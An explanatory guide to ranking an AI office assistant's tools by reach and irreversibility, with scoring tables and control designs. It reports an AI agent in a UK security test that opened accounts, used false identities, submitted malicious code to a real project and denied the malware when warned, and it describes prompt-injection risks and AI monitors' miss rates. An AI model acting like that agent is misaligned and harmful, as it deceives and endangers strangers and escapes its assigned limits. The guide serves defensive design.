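| Sealed machine | Try to reach outside servers from inside, and repeat after every configuration change | Confirms that parties per call are 0 | A short test each time |
| Internet access | Allow-list of sites, enforced outside the sandbox | Parties per call fall from thousands to the sites on the list | The agent has to ask before using a new site |
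| Live credentials | Read-only login, with changes and backups under separate logins | The agent can no longer change or delete anything by itself, though it can still leak what it reads | Someone has to approve each change |
| Publishing | A person releases each package, with a login the agent cannot reach | Nothing reaches the public until that person acts | Every release waits for a reviewer |

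## Web forms and browser control

An agent that can fill in web forms can reach the people who use a piece of software without a code tool, because most sites that host code accept proposed changes through a web page. It can also book a van, open an account or complain to a regulator. The operator therefore has to rank a form tool by the services it can reach.

### What submitting a form does

When a visitor submits a form, the browser sends the contents of its fields to an address the site has chosen. The program at that address determines what happens next. thoughtbot's *HTTP safety doesn't happen by accident* lists running a program, sending an email and leaving "a permanent mark on the Web" as possible results.

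Every web request starts with a method, a word that indicates what kind of request it is. Browsers use GET to fetch a page and usually POST to submit a completed form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for web requests, also called RFC 9110, classifies GET as safe and POST as unsafe. A method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the browser neither requests nor expects a change on the server.

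This definition covers what the browser requests, which may differ from what the server does. Even a well-built site may log a GET request or charge an advertiser when somebody follows a link. Some sites make more substantial changes. In 2005, Willison described a Google tool that loaded links in advance to speed up browsing. On some password-protected sites, this amounted to clicking every "delete this" link, and it bypassed the confirmation prompts.

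Under the standard of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve data, which allows exceptions if a developer has weighed the consequences. RFC 9110 is stricter and requires site owners to disable other actions for safe methods such as GET, but nobody enforces it. Many links in emails still confirm a subscription or cancel a booking as soon as someone opens them. An agent that opens every link in an inbox to read the pages could do both.

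An operator can't assume that every GET request is harmless, or that every POST request changes something, since many services use POST for searches too long or complicated to fit in a web address.

### The service behind the form sets the reach

The effects in this table are typical ones, which an operator should check for each site.

| What the form does | Whom one submission reaches | What the sender can take back |
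|---|---|---|
| Sends a contact message | The staff who read one inbox | Nothing, once somebody has read it |
| Places an order | The seller, and perhaps a courier | The order, until the seller's cancellation deadline |
| Files a complaint | An agency, and the person or company it concerns | The complaint, but not the work it has already caused |
| Proposes a code change | The maintainers and everyone who gets notifications from the project | The proposal, but not the notifications |
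| Opens an account | The service at first, then anyone the account can contact | The account, but not what it has sent |

Opening an account needs the most attention because it gives the agent a new channel. The office assistant's form tool has no saved logins, but it can still open accounts on the many services that let anyone sign up. If the assistant can also read a mailbox, it can complete sign-ups that require email confirmation.

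Even a booking can harm someone who has no connection with the user. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports that an agent in Australia, whose user wanted a place in an early gym class, broke into the gym's system and removed another customer's reservation. A legitimate booking form would not have allowed that, so its score should reflect only what the form accepts, while an open browser should score much worse.

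### The UK institute's incident

The best-documented case of an agent using ordinary web access against strangers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

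In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, which also published the harmful package in Anthropic's test, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI traced most of the activity to a single Mythos 5 agent, which kept going for about 34 hours:

1. The agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a real software project that matched one of them. A second developer came to its attention through a similar coincidence. Neither had anything to do with the test.
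2. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code.
3. It emailed both developers under invented names and made five file transfers.
4. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and substituted another malicious version. It used a second account, posing as an independent reviewer, to vouch for the code.
5. The maintainer refused the change.

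According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the proposed change, if accepted, would have compromised anyone developing the software and later anyone who downloaded its installers. A single proposal to one maintainer could therefore have reached all the project's new users.

Other agents in the exercise also acted on the live internet. The table groups the main behaviours by whom they reached, so its rows don't correspond to the 19 actions.

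| What agents did | Whom it reached | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed malicious code to a public project | The maintainer and anyone following the discussion | The maintainer refused it |
| Created false identities to support the proposal | The same people | The maintainer still refused |
| Sent emails and files under invented names | Two developers | AISI found no resulting harm |
| Posted harmful instructions for AI coding assistants | Any assistant that read them | AISI found no resulting harm |
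| Left messages and a working login in public for other test agents | Later agents, and anyone else who looked | Later agents used them |
| Opened accounts with six providers of internet addressing and traffic-forwarding services | The providers | The attack that GPT-5.6 Sol was preparing failed |

The details of the shared login and the six providers come from iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The shared login matters most for onward spread. The agents were working on separate runs and AISI had not intended any channel between them, but a public website served as one. An operator who counts only the agents connected to the office assistant's own chat would miss this route.

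The counts aren't reliable failure rates for comparing the two models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, about 21% of that model's 43 runs. The remaining one is about 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The Hacker News points out that nobody has shown that the two models faced matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

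### Why it happened and what limited the harm

AISI's main explanation is that the agent kept trying to finish its task. The task was hard, and an error in some prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The prompts didn't forbid contacting or deceiving people online. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, told Inside AI Policy that the AI had gone well beyond its assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. In Schneier's view, better prompts might have prevented this deception, but no prompt can rule out every misreading. An operator's instruction to an agent, such as "only use the booking site", can be misread too.

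AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions. Neither model is publicly available in the configuration AISI tested, and there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that its targets were real. At one point it reasoned that GitHub was probably genuine, but it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise.

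People prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious outsider ran it only in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026), so the attempt had a small real effect. Red Sky Alliance, in a second-hand account, also credits GitHub's practice of not running automated checks on a newcomer's proposal until a maintainer approves them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

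No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to, so making it harder to escape would have made no difference. Limiting where the agents could sign up and post would have prevented most of these actions. AISI has since stopped giving agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests. It now requires a reason for each grant of access and is building finer network controls.

### Would other agents do the same?

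In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside its task. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran the models on them, and no request left the simulation.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
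| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

The low figures for newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models often suspected they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because the model said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

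The models' reasons for stopping are more useful for a ranking. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on the plan after failing to get an email or GitHub account. GPT-5.5's 0% may therefore be partly due to obstacles that another site would not have. For models like these, blocking them from opening accounts could be more effective than appealing to their judgement.

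A second experiment tested that judgement directly. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, after editing the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As they added more, the model more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task.

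Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. That is a large improvement, but a 12% failure rate is still far too high for the instruction to be the only control. The researchers note that such an instruction would often come from the developer or the user instead, but they still find the result concerning. They attribute the behavior to motivated reasoning, similar to the biased reasoning that Anthropic blamed for its own incidents. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file.

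If the model decides which submissions are serious enough to need a person's approval, it may not ask about the worst ones. The operator should instead have ordinary software decide, based on the site and the type of request.

### What each submission costs its recipient

A form submission that does no damage can still take someone hours to review. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program, had this problem with AI-written reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI-generated junk and only about 5% identified a real vulnerability.

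The curl project was receiving about two reports a week. Three or four members of its seven-person security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so a worthless one could take up 1.5 to 12 hours of work. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

As far as Stenberg's account shows, people used AI to write these reports and then sent them themselves, so they are not evidence of agents filing reports on their own. Stenberg also praised a batch of AI-assisted findings from one researcher that led to dozens of fixes, so AI help was not the whole problem.

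At 120 submissions an hour, an agent that somebody stopped after half an hour would have filed 60 reports. A small team would need between 90 and 720 hours to check them all with the same care. The score sheet would correctly show a reach of one small team, but it would leave out nearly all of the harm. An operator can deal with this by capping submissions at a number the recipient could reasonably handle, such as one or two a day for a bug-report form.

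Ending rewards may discourage people who are after money, but it would not discourage an agent whose task is to find and report flaws.

### What browser agents ask before submitting

Developers of browser agents usually limit which sites an agent can use and require it to ask the user before certain actions. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) describes two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome's agent was to ask the user before opening certain sensitive sites, such as a bank's, and before signing in with a saved password. It was also to ask before completing a purchase, making a payment or sending a message.

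Anthropic took a similar approach when it began testing a browser extension for Claude in August 2025. Users could grant or withdraw access site by site, and Claude requested confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. These products change quickly, so an operator should test a harmless example of each action on the current version to see whether it triggers a confirmation request.

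Asking the user for approval suits the actions that users worry about most. Opening a free account or filing a complaint costs nothing and may not look like sending a message, so an agent might do either without asking. Sign-ups should always require approval, because the AISI agent needed an account before it could pressure anyone on GitHub.

Some sites send form entries as the visitor types them, to save a draft or to follow up on abandoned orders. On these sites, a confirmation at the submit button can still stop the order, but it comes too late to keep confidential data from the site. The software has to ask for confirmation before the agent types such data into the page.

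### Limits by site, by request and by confirmation

An operator could apply three kinds of limit to a form tool. The AISI case shows where each would help.

| Limit | Effect in the AISI case | Where it fails | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed sites | Blocks the file transfers and the six providers | The malicious proposal still gets through if GitHub is on the list for downloads | Somebody has to add each new site |
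| Allow only requests meant to retrieve | Blocks most sign-ups, posts and proposals on every site | Some sites make changes on a GET, and a web address can carry data out | Breaks searches and downloads that use POST |
| Ask a person before each submission | Can block all of it, if the person recognises the problem | The person may be absent or approve too quickly | One interruption for each form |

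A list of sites works badly when the same site is used for both reading and writing. Programmers download software from GitHub, but the agent also opened accounts and approached the maintainer there. A limit by request type separates those uses much better, but less neatly than the standard suggests, because Git, the usual program for copying software from GitHub, uses POST even when it only downloads. The operator would have to make an exception for the address Git uses or have the agent download an archive file instead.

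Software also has to read a request's method to block requests by method. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a filter outside the browser can read the name of the site but not whether the request is a GET or a POST. The operator can put the check in the browser or use a proxy that decrypts traffic. A check in the browser doesn't cover the code tool, which can send requests without using the browser.

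A new method, QUERY, slightly complicates this kind of limit. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) reports that the web's standards body added it in June. Like GET, QUERY is meant only to retrieve, but it carries its search terms in the body of the request, as POST does. In time this should let operators block POST without breaking so many searches. However, an agent could also send a whole confidential document in the body of a "safe" request. Logs that record only web addresses would miss the contents, so an operator who allows QUERY should log or check the body as well. InfoQ expects adoption to take years, and until then most offices can block QUERY with almost no disruption.

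For the office assistant, a combination of limits would work better than any single one. The assistant could read from a moderately long list of sites, submit a few named forms freely, and ask a person before submitting any others. With these limits, an AISI-style agent could still have found the two developers, but it couldn't have opened an account to approach them without somebody's approval. The office would lose little, since most of its forms go to the same suppliers and booking sites every week.

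### The score sheet for a known form and an open browser

The known form in this example changes delivery dates with one supplier. It goes to the supplier's staff, publishes nothing and can't create a charge. The open browser can visit any site and open accounts, but has no saved logins or payment details. Both tools are limited to 120 calls an hour. Submitting the known form takes one call, but each click or typed field in the browser is a separate call, so the agent could submit a ten-call form there 12 times an hour.

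| Value | Single known form | Open browser | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties per call | 1 supplier | Everyone who follows the page, or the public | The form's destination; in the AISI case, a public discussion that strangers joined |
| Calls per hour | 120, each a submission | 120, or about 12 submissions | The host software's limit, and an assumed ten calls per form |
| Time to first effect | Seconds | Seconds | Assumed; the operator should test it |
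| Recall window | One hour, or less if the supplier acts sooner | None for messages, public posts or data already sent | The supplier's assumed deadline for changes; for the browser, how these services usually work |
| Onward spread (m) | About 0.1, if the supplier sometimes tells a courier | No fixed limit | An assumed average for the form; for the browser, later AISI agents used accounts and messages that another had left, but nobody has measured a rate |
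| Maximum loss | $0 in direct charges | $0 in direct charges, until the agent obtains payment details | The assumed settings |

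## Ranking a full set of tools: a worked example

Some entries in the score sheets are hard to compare, such as "public" for a web form and 100 recipients for an email. To rank the office assistant's six tools, the operator first has to convert these entries to the same units. The table does this for the assistant before any limits are applied to it. A dagger (†) marks an assumed number, which an operator should replace with a setting or a test result.

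| Tool | Parties per call | Calls per hour | Parties available | Recall window | Onward spread (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | 100† | 120† | 10,000† | None | 0.2† |
| Submit web forms | 100† per submission | 12† submissions | No limit | None | 0.2† |
| Fetch pages | 1 | 120† | No limit | None | 0† |
| Pay invoices | 1 | 120† | 200† | Five banking days for simple errors, none for fraud | 0† |
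| Post to team chat | 12† | 120† | 12† | One minute† | 0.1† |
| Run code | 5† | 120† | 5† | None | 0† |

"Parties available" is the number of different people or systems a tool can contact. For email, it is the number of addresses in the company's records. The code tool can contact five permitted sites, none of which lets it publish anything. Each form submission is a public post, which we assume reaches 100 new readers. All effects start within a minute of the call†, too soon for anyone to cancel it. Each tool has its own limit on calls, so all six can run at once.

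### Pairs that need no weights

Suppose somebody stops the assistant after one hour. Total reach is parties per call × calls per hour × hours, up to the number of parties available, divided by 1 − m. Speed is the number of parties reached in the first minute, when each tool can make two calls. Irreversibility is a judgement on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0 if the operator can always undo the effect
- 1 if the operator has at least a day to undo it
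- 2 if the operator can undo only some effects, or has only a short time
- 3 if the operator can undo nothing

| Tool | Total reach after one hour | First minute | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | 100 × 120 = 12,000, but only 10,000 available; 10,000 ÷ 0.8 = 12,500 | 200 | 3 |
| Submit web forms | 100 × 12 = 1,200; 1,200 ÷ 0.8 = 1,500 | 0 | 3 |
| Fetch pages | 1 × 120 = 120 | 2 | 3 |
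| Pay invoices | 1 × 120 = 120 | 2 | 2 |
| Post to team chat | 12 members, however many posts; 12 ÷ 0.9 = 13 | 12 | 2 |
| Run code | 5 sites, however many calls | 5 | 3 |

The form tool reaches nobody in the first minute because filling in one form takes ten calls, or five minutes.

The operator places one tool above another only if it is at least as bad in all three columns and worse in at least one. Email passes this test against the other five tools, so it ranks first. Page fetching ranks above payments because the two are equal on reach and speed but the operator can reverse some payments. The test orders six of the 15 pairs, and no choice of weights can change those orderings.

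Many people would object to ranking page fetching above payments. The three columns measure spread and leave out money. If the operator adds maximum loss as a fourth column, payments are worse in that column, so neither tool ranks above the other. The operator should therefore choose the columns before looking at the results.

### Weights for the remaining pairs

The other nine pairs involve a trade-off. A form submission, for example, reaches far more people than a chat post but takes longer. To compare them, the operator converts reach and speed to points by counting digits, so a reach of 12,500 people scores five points, 120 scores three and zero scores zero. Each extra point means roughly ten times as many people.

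Each tool's score is the weighted sum of its points for reach, speed and irreversibility. The table uses three assumed sets of weights, each listed in that order.

| Tool | Points | Reach first (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Speed first (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | Irreversibility first (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | 5, 3, 3 | 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 4.0 | 1.5 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 3.6 | 1.0 + 0.3 + 2.1 = 3.4 |
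| Submit web forms | 4, 0, 3 | 2.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0 + 2.1 = 2.9 |
| Fetch pages | 3, 1, 3 | 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.4 | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 | 0.6 + 0.1 + 2.1 = 2.8 |
| Pay invoices | 3, 1, 2 | 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.2 | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.7 | 0.6 + 0.1 + 1.4 = 2.1 |
| Post to team chat | 2, 2, 2 | 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 | 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 1.4 = 2.0 |
| Run code | 1, 1, 3 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 2.1 = 2.4 |

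Seven of the nine pairs change places under at least one of the other sets of weights.

- Putting speed first moves chat from fifth to second, above forms, page fetching and payments. It also moves forms from second to fifth, below page fetching and payments.
- Putting irreversibility first moves code from last to fourth, above payments and chat.

Only forms over code and page fetching over code hold under all three sets.

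The operator can often find the exact weights at which two tools swap ranks. Forms score one point higher than page fetching for reach and one point lower for speed, so forms rank higher as long as reach has more weight than speed. Someone who disagrees with the ranking can then argue about that choice of weights. If nobody can defend a choice, it is better to treat the two tools as tied and give them the same controls.

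### Five minutes, one hour and three days

The next table repeats the ranking for three stopping times, using the reach-first weights. Only the points for reach change.

| Tool | Five minutes: reach and score | One hour: reach and score | Three days: reach and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250; 3.5 | 12,500; 4.0 | 12,500; 4.0 |
| Submit web forms | 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125; 2.1 | 1,500; 2.6 | 86,400 ÷ 0.8 = 108,000; 3.6 |
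| Fetch pages | 10; 1.9 | 120; 2.4 | 120 × 72 = 8,640; 2.9 |
| Pay invoices | 10; 1.7 | 120; 2.2 | 200, all the payees available; 2.2 |
| Post to team chat | 13; 2.0 | 13; 2.0 | 13; 2.0 |
| Run code | 5; 1.4 | 5; 1.4 | 5; 1.4 |

After five minutes, chat ranks third because it has already reached everyone it can. It falls to fifth after an hour, when page fetching and payments have passed it.

The agent runs out of email addresses after 50 minutes, but its form submissions keep reaching new readers. By the third day, forms have reached nearly nine times as many people as email, so email no longer leads in every column. Forms would still overtake email if each submission reached only 12 people instead of the assumed 100.

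Email nevertheless keeps the higher score after three days because of its speed in the first minute. An operator who takes three days to notice a problem should give speed less weight, since that early advantage matters little to them. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, forms overtake email, scoring 4.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 4.8 against 3.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 4.4. Operators should therefore choose weights based on how long they take to detect problems.

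### Four changes to the settings

The operator now tries four changes, one at a time:

1. A recipient allow-list of 50† addresses. Email then reaches 50 ÷ 0.8 = 63 people at most. Its points are 2, 2 and 3, and its score is 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2.
2. A payment cap of $1,000† a month, where the account holds $50,000†.
3. No internet access for code. The code tool then reaches nobody and scores 0.
4. Forms limited to ten† named suppliers, who act at once† and pass little on (m = 0.1†). Forms then reach one supplier in five minutes and 10 ÷ 0.9 = 11 parties from the first hour on. Their points are 2, 0 and 3, and their score is 1.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.6.

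The totals below add up the reach of all six tools. They are upper limits, because someone who gets both an email and a chat post counts twice.

| Change | Order after one hour | Total, five minutes | Total, one hour | Total, three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Email, forms, fetching, payments, chat, code | 1,413 | 14,258 | 129,358 |
| Recipient allow-list | Forms, fetching, email and payments tied, chat, code | 226 | 1,821 | 116,921 |
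| Payment cap | Same as with no change | 1,413 | 14,258 | 129,358 |
| No internet for code | Same as with no change | 1,408 | 14,253 | 129,353 |
| Named sites for forms | Email, fetching, payments, chat, forms, code | 1,289 | 12,769 | 21,369 |
| All four | Fetching, email and payments tied, chat, forms, code | 97 | 327 | 8,927 |

The recipient allow-list lowers total spread most if somebody stops the assistant within about eight hours. If it runs longer than that, limiting forms to named sites lowers total spread more. An operator who checks the assistant every hour should start with the allow-list, while one who leaves it running over a long weekend should start by limiting forms.

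The operator needs both limits. The allow-list covers only the email tool, so an agent with an unrestricted form tool could sign up for free webmail and write to the same 10,000 people. With both limits in place, the one-hour total is 332.

The payment cap does not limit spread, because the assistant could split $1,000 into 200 payments of $5 to different payees. The cap is worth having because it lowers the maximum loss by 98%. A list of permitted payees would reduce the reach.

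Cutting off the code tool makes almost no difference here, but only because it was already limited to five permitted sites. If the tool could reach the whole internet and contact ten new servers a second†, it would reach 3,000 servers in five minutes and 36,000 in an hour. Cutting it off would then be the most effective of the four changes at all three stopping times.

With all four changes, page fetching accounts for 97% of the three-day total. Most of those 8,640 requests would carry no meaningful information to the sites that receive them, unless the assistant has read something confidential.

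### How one tool raises another's rank

The 10,000 email addresses come from the company's customer records. If the assistant had no access to those records, knew only 50 regular contacts and didn't collect addresses from the web, email would reach 63 people and score 2.2, the same as with the allow-list. It would then rank below forms and page fetching.

Now the operator adds a customer lookup tool. It only reads the company's own data, so it doesn't affect outsiders and would come last in any ranking of individual tools. But it raises email's reach from 63 people to 12,500 and email's score from 2.2 to 4.0, which puts email first. Removing the lookup tool would lower total spread exactly as much as the allow-list does.

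A new tool can also change what another tool can leak. For example, once the assistant can read company files, page fetching can send out their contents, but page fetching's five values and score stay the same. Model Context Protocol points out that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because its risk depends on the agent's other tools.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known description of this problem. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

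- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- a way to send data out

The three can come from separate tools or from one. Willison's example of a single tool is GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

Companies had fixed almost all of the known cases in their own products, usually by closing the route out. Those fixes do not help users who combine tools from different suppliers. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He concludes that these users should avoid the combination entirely.

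For the office assistant, that would mean giving up a lot. Page fetching alone provides two of the three capabilities, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, so an assistant that can also read company files has the full trifecta with two tools.

The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. A stranger's text could also make the assistant pay a false invoice, which requires no data theft.

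### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that a spam message tricks into forwarding the user's inbox. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

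An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could start by browsing the web, then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the untrusted text is still in its context.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can act only on systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

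Ayzenberg's answer protects the user but not necessarily anyone else. One of Meta's examples, a research assistant, browses in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private information, but it can fill in forms and send many requests to any site. It satisfies the rule, yet a similar tool reaches more people than any other in the three-day ranking. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test also needed no private data of their own to pressure a stranger's software project.

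Meta also says that the rule does not deal with spam, an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to giving each agent only the access it needs.

An operator can use the rule alongside the ranking by adding a yes-or-no column to the list of tools for each of the three properties. If every column has at least one "yes", each tool that can send data or change something needs a control, even if its score is low.

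Anthropic's security team also assesses the agent as a whole. Its *Zero risk isn't the job* starts with what untrusted content an agent takes in, and treats the agent-specific risk as near zero if there is none. That is reasonable for prompt injection but too optimistic as a general rule, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so during a routine task, with no attacker involved.

### Fixed tiers or a rating for each call

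A ranking gives each tool a fixed place, which makes the ranking simple to audit. Narayanan and Nagaraj, for example, divide their scores into three tiers, with cutoffs at 28.5 and 15.2 out of 38. The business manager responsible for an agent assigns its impact rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. An auditor can recompute the tier and see who made each judgement.

Fixed tiers don't account for what a tool is doing in a given call. Stein rates a tool's stakes by the occupation it supports, using a US government database that scores how much each occupation's decisions matter. This method suits a large survey, but it gives every call to the same tool the same stakes. NIST notes that a risk-based classification will depend on how an organisation deploys the tool.

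Each call can instead be rated by its data and arguments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) did this for 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents, using Claude to score each call's risk from 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2. Narayanan and Nagaraj's tool weights instead put executing a trade far above reading internal data. A tier based on whether a tool reads or writes would not reflect how sensitive the records are.

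Some of the trades may have been simulated, which Anthropic could not check, so the rating of 2.2 may be too low for real trades. Claude also rated each call without seeing the others, so it might rate reading a file and then fetching a page as two harmless calls, even if the fetch sends out the file's contents.

Labels for secrecy and trust solve that problem because they follow data from one call to the next. But Kolluri and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are correct.

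The two methods therefore cover each other's weaknesses. A fixed tier still applies when a label is wrong, and a rating can stop a dangerous call to a low-ranked tool.

### A ceiling for each tool, with ratings beneath it

An operator can combine the two by setting a fixed ceiling on what each tool may do without a person's approval, and having software rate each call below that ceiling by its labels and arguments. The software can block a call based on its rating, but any call above the ceiling still needs a person's approval.

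Suppose the ceiling for email is 20† recipients an hour, and the ceiling for payments is $200† per payment and $1,000† a month, to listed suppliers. Below these ceilings, a payment needs a trusted context, and an email needs either a trusted context or recipients who are allowed to read the data.

| Call | Ceiling | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a public price list to one customer | Below | Anyone may read it | Runs |
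| Email the salary file to an outsider after reading a web page | Below | Untrusted context, and the recipient may not read the file | Asks a person |
| Email the price list to 5,000 customers | Above | Makes no difference | Asks a person |
| Pay a listed supplier $150 at the user's request | Below | Trusted context | Runs |
| Pay a listed supplier $150 because an emailed invoice says so | Below | Untrusted context | Asks a person |
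| Pay a listed supplier $5,000 at the user's request | Above | Makes no difference | Asks a person |

The ceiling limits the damage from bad labels. If every label were wrong for an hour, email could reach 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 people instead of 12,500. Over three days it could reach 20 × 72 ÷ 0.8 = 1,800, so an hourly ceiling needs a daily or weekly one as well. Payments could lose $1,000 in a month. The ranking helps the operator set the ceilings, with the strictest for the tools at the top.

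Both layers would still let the assistant send a confidential file to the wrong Maria at the user's request, unless the operator removes the exception for trusted contexts.

Claude Code already uses a similar combination in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, built-in tools that cannot change anything run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project, which users can check and undo through version control. A second AI model reviews every other action, including shell commands and web fetches. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Users can also set fixed rules that block an action or require approval, which apply before the model's review.

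Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions:

- It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.
- It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, or about nine.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below that.

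That failure rate is a good reason to keep a fixed ceiling that no model's judgement can override. Human approval is imperfect too, since Claude Code's users accepted 93% of the requests they saw, and Anthropic warns that people stop paying attention. Anthropic still advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes systems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default since 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another setting.

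## Testing the ranking against logs and incidents

A ranking predicts the worst each tool can do, and the operator can test that prediction. Before the agent goes live, the operator can have it repeat real tasks in a copy of the office's systems. Once it is live, logs show what it did and how long it took someone to notice.

### Replaying tasks in a copy

For the office assistant, a replay test has five steps:

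1. Copy the mailboxes, chat, files and supplier records, and replace every outside party with an account the operator controls. Emails to suppliers then go to test mailboxes, and payments go to a test bank account.
2. Check from inside the copy that nothing can reach the real internet.
3. Save the state of every system in the copy.
4. Give the agent a few dozen tasks taken from past requests, and record all traffic that leaves its machine.
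5. Save the state again, and match every difference to a tool call and an entry in the list of effects.

If the agent caused a difference that has no entry, the list is incomplete. Some differences come from backups and other routine jobs, so the operator should also run the copy for the same length of time without the agent.

Comparing the two saved states is more reliable than asking the agent what it did, since it may report deleting an email that is still in the mailbox. But the comparison misses data the agent sends out without changing anything, and anything it creates and then deletes between the two saves. The traffic record and the services' logs help fill those gaps.

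The operator should repeat step 2 before every test. In August 2026, Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside the sandbox.

One run per task is too few. If the agent takes an unexpected route in 5% of runs, ten runs will miss it 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The operator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

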